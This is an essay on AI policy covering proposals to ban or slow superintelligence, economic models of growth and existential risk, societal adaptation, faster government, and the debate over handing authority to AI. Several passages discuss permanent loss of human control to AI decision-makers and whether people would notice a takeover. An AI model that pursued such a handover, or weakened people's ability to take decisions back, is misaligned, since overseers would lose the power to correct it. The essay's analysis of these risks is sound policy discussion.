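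Von Neumann thought an industrial civilisation would accept a ban on invention only after the disasters it feared had happened. The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence hope that a bad scare will be enough. In their announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cite the July break-in at Hugging Face and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

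The bill's definition is a weak point. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and the magazine Reason argued in November that this would outlaw models already on sale. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That line is also hard to draw, since Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

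In March, Sanders had proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could spot a building site much more easily than they could judge whether a model is superintelligent. But the moratorium would leave existing data centres running, and it would delay harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

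Some of the people building AI also say they need more time. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give safety researchers another year or two. Yet his company told investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while continuing to develop AI quickly itself.

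In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates whether a slowdown could be long enough to help and short enough for the leader to stay ahead. He takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group proposes that outside assessors hold each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to a limit such as 1 per cent a month, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

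In Gan's example, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Without further safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. If the company uses all of its computing power for this research, each halving takes about three months, for a total of 17 months. A year's delay gives the company 30 months, so it could still just finish if safety research were 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If the research is any less productive, no plan can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

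The company's computing power doubles every six months, so it can spend the early months entirely on safety. If it starts its original path a year late, it has four times as much computing power and needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to follow that path. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

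These figures are more useful for showing how a slowdown would work than for estimating how much it would achieve. The 75 per cent is the forecasters' judgement, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. An 8 per cent chance of permanently losing control would be intolerable in any other industry. Gan leaves the rival's behaviour out of the model, although a rival that saw the leader pause might speed up or agree to pause too.

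Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that slowed every company would avoid the problem, because each would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors.

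Such a law would still apply only within one country. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the Trump administration wants to win the race with China, according to PBS. The leading country could pause briefly without falling behind, but a permanent ban needs agreement between governments that can inspect each other, and governments have not reached such an agreement on autonomous weapons.

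### The argument that faster growth is safer

A slowdown helps only if it lowers the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that slowing technology across the board usually raises it. The paper assumes that each stage of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, for instance because people can engineer germs but cannot yet make vaccines quickly. If safer stages lie ahead, faster progress shortens the time spent in the dangerous ones. If humanity stopped for good at a stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000.

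The argument depends on how speed affects the yearly risk. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 20 years at the present pace and 10 years at double that pace.

| Pace | Risk per year | Years of danger | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 per cent | 20 | 82 per cent |
| Double, with no effect on yearly risk | 1 per cent | 10 | 90 per cent |
| Double, with yearly risk doubled | 2 per cent | 10 | 82 per cent |
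| Double, with yearly risk quadrupled | 4 per cent | 10 | 66 per cent |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this with an exponent, ζ (zeta). If the yearly risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, the time spent in danger is proportional to 1/speed, and so

total risk ∝ speed^ζ × (1/speed) = speed^(ζ − 1)

Speed makes people safer if ζ is below 1 and less safe if it is above 1. In the table, ζ is 0 in the second row, 1 in the third and 2 in the fourth.

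Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI. It is low for dangers that already exist and will remain until someone solves them, such as old nuclear arsenals. It is probably high for dangers that come from releasing systems before anyone has tested them. It could also rise suddenly. An institution that can barely manage a problem that doubles every year may lose control completely when the problem doubles every six months, and the harm could then grow far more than fourfold.

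The other half of the model concerns governments, which should spend more on safety as people get richer, because additional purchases then matter less to people and staying alive matters more. The yearly risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and some find in pollution. In the paper's main illustration, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of long-term survival from 65 per cent to about 65.7 per cent.

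An ideal government would also react to a dangerous burst of speed. If people in the fourth row of the table have the preferences that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their illustration, the equations imply that the government would hold the yearly risk to about 1.3 per cent instead of 4. The chance of survival would be 88 per cent, higher than at the present pace, but the government would have to cut consumption by 43 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation, but no plausible correction brings the share near 43 per cent.

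The paper itself gives a counterexample in which safety policies improve with time, whatever technology does, so that after t years they have cut the danger of any given technology to 1/(1 + t)² of what it was. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the yearly risk is proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2). When k is below 1, the risks over all future years add up to a finite number and people have a chance of surviving. When k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even if the risk falls every year. Courts and treaties improve largely with time, regardless of technology, so this case may describe AI better than the paper's main one.

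Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim less, writing that their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. The result also applies to a general speed-up and does not cover advancing AI alone. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to oppose permanent stagnation, but it has little bearing on a one-year delay to frontier AI that does not slow vaccine research.

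Wealth may also fail to make rivals careful. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first version, objected that countries, however rich, buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The nuclear arsenals of two of the world's most powerful states support this objection.

### Preparing before the rush

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that human research grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of research AI can do would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it caught up with human research. They imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis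 lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, including people, only the dates would change. The paper therefore offers a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It argues that people would make more mistakes in a fast century than in a slow one, and that they could make fewer by doing some of the work beforehand. It does not claim that the fast century would be worse overall.

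Most problems, such as finding a better way to store nuclear waste, could wait, because superintelligent AI might solve them better and more cheaply than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask which problems can't wait, and deciding who may control the most powerful AI is one of them. Some problems, such as a new weapon that weaker AI makes possible, arrive before superintelligent AI does. For others, the chance to act disappears early. Reforming a legislature takes years, the first rules about who owns resources in space will become a precedent, and countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it. Finally, some decisions determine when superintelligent AI can help, how good its help is and who gets it.

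Their proposed preparations include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools for negotiation and forecasting, and removing rules that keep advanced AI out of government offices. They also want responsible people to hold more of the power over superintelligence, but this is the least useful proposal because companies and governments generally consider themselves responsible.

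Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, objected in an interview with Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people should feel a need first and the government should then respond. Early rules can also miss important developments, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act missed ChatGPT. These are good reasons to avoid detailed rules for machines that don't exist, but weaker reasons to avoid preparations that would help in many different futures, such as training inspectors. Even a reactive government can respond in time only if it already has an agency able to carry out what the public wants.

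### Limiting the damage

AI companies disagree about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Containment gets harder with time because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $400,000 in five years, and many more people could build it.

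In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and ask how to reduce the harm when they do. They propose three groups of measures, which act at different points between the misuse of a system and its final effects.

| Kind of measure | What it does | Example: a fake video released on the eve of an election |
|---|---|---|
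| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use less likely | A law that punishes the people who make it |
| Defence | Stops the use from causing harm | News organisations that can quickly prove it is fake |
| Remedy | Reduces the harm afterwards | A court that can order a new vote |

When several defences are in place, some can fail without disaster as long as another works. Defences can also help against dangers that nobody has predicted. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week can keep operating through either an AI-written cyberattack or an ordinary power cut. People who want faster growth and people who want a pause can therefore both support spending on defences.

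But adaptation also takes time. A country needs years to replace old hospital equipment, while a new attack can spread in days. The organisations least able to pay are usually the most exposed, as the owners of old refrigeration controllers have found. Some harms also have no remedy. Bernardi and colleagues include the loss of control to AI decision-makers among their cases, but a society that had permanently lost control would have nobody with the power to repair the harm, so only avoidance and defence can help.

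### Faster government

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI could speed up much of a government's work.

| Work | What AI could do quickly | What would still need people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Compare every site's records with images and sensor readings | Visiting doubtful sites and hearing the owner's side |
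| Forecasting | Update estimates daily and test many possible futures | Deciding which forecast is worth acting on |
| Negotiation | Search for terms that every party might accept | Getting consent from governments and voters |
| Drafting | Write a rule and find conflicts with existing law | Debating the rule, voting on it and answering for it |

Suppose an agency takes six months to notice a problem, six to draft a rule, and 12 to consult the public, get approval and put the rule into effect. If AI cuts the first two stages to a month each, the total delay falls from 24 months to 14. If the delay can be at most 1.44 doubling times, the agency could then control a problem that doubles every ten months, up from one that doubles every 17. To cut the delay much further, the agency would have to shorten the 12 months of consultation, approval and implementation, which depend on people.

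Some of that year is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American officials held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. Legislators could shorten such notice periods in an emergency without delegating any decisions to AI, but outsiders would then have less time to find mistakes. Regulated firms will also have AI, and a company that can produce 10,000 pages of objections overnight could slow an agency down as much as the agency's own software speeds it up.

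An agency under pressure will therefore be tempted to let AI read the objections, then weigh them, and then make the decision. Each step would shorten the delay. Eventually the agency might keep pace with AI, but with officials signing decisions they had not made and could not explain.

### Who should decide

AI companies argued in public about such a handover in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once self-driving cars are shown to kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on a human driver means more people die. If AI becomes better than any official at preventing disasters or curing disease, they think refusing to let it decide could be just as wrong.

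Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said that asking people to give up their say over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch. Neither named Anthropic. Ball calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety, only some of whom welcome it.

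In a post printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-government for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He has mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a drug, and would slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from improving itself too fast. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

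Axios stood by its report, which also quoted Amodei. In a newspaper interview in February, he had said that where lives and safety are at stake, people would want to "turn it over" to AI. His post defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not explain the one from February. He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. All these executives earn money from automation and now say publicly that people should govern.

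Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring who is responsible for what they do, according to Catholic World News. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. He said many of the ethical principles are already known, but the world lacks institutions, above all international ones, to put them into practice.

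Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it does not determine what a government may delegate, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as ranking targets and checking claims for disability benefit. A minister can keep full legal authority over both while software decides nearly every case. The Pope's condition is also hard to meet, since American officers had the final say over each strike in Iran and still approved the one on the school.

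A better test is whether people could take the work back. A city can quickly ban self-driving cars if they start hitting cyclists, because residents still know how to drive. A benefits office that has dismissed its assessors and no longer understands how its software decides can't stop using the software, even though the law allows it to. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) raises the question of whether people would notice that they were losing this ability. An office could find out by having trained staff decide a random sample of cases without the software and comparing the results. This would cost money and slow some decisions, but it would maintain the staff's skills and give citizens someone who could explain a decision.

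### Wisdom as well as speed

In an essay quoted by Quartz, Amodei doubts whether human institutions "possess the maturity to wield" the power that AI will bring. This maturity, often called wisdom, in this argument means choosing good ends and knowing when to hold back. Making an institution faster does not automatically give it more of either. For example, a planning office with excellent AI could meet its target for new factories in half the time without anyone asking whether the town wanted them.

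Intelligence does not guarantee wisdom. Von Neumann was among the quickest thinkers of his century, and in 1950 he advocated a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union. The Cold War ended without the nuclear war he wanted to start on better terms, although that doesn't prove he was wrong. A superintelligent adviser might warn against such a plan, and people should listen if it did. They would still need to decide what they were trying to protect, and to refrain from using even an effective weapon if it would destroy what they valued.

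Leaders often need time to choose restraint. In October 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but within a week he had settled on a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, believed that the group would have chosen a different course, "filled with far more risks", if it had been forced to decide in 24 hours.
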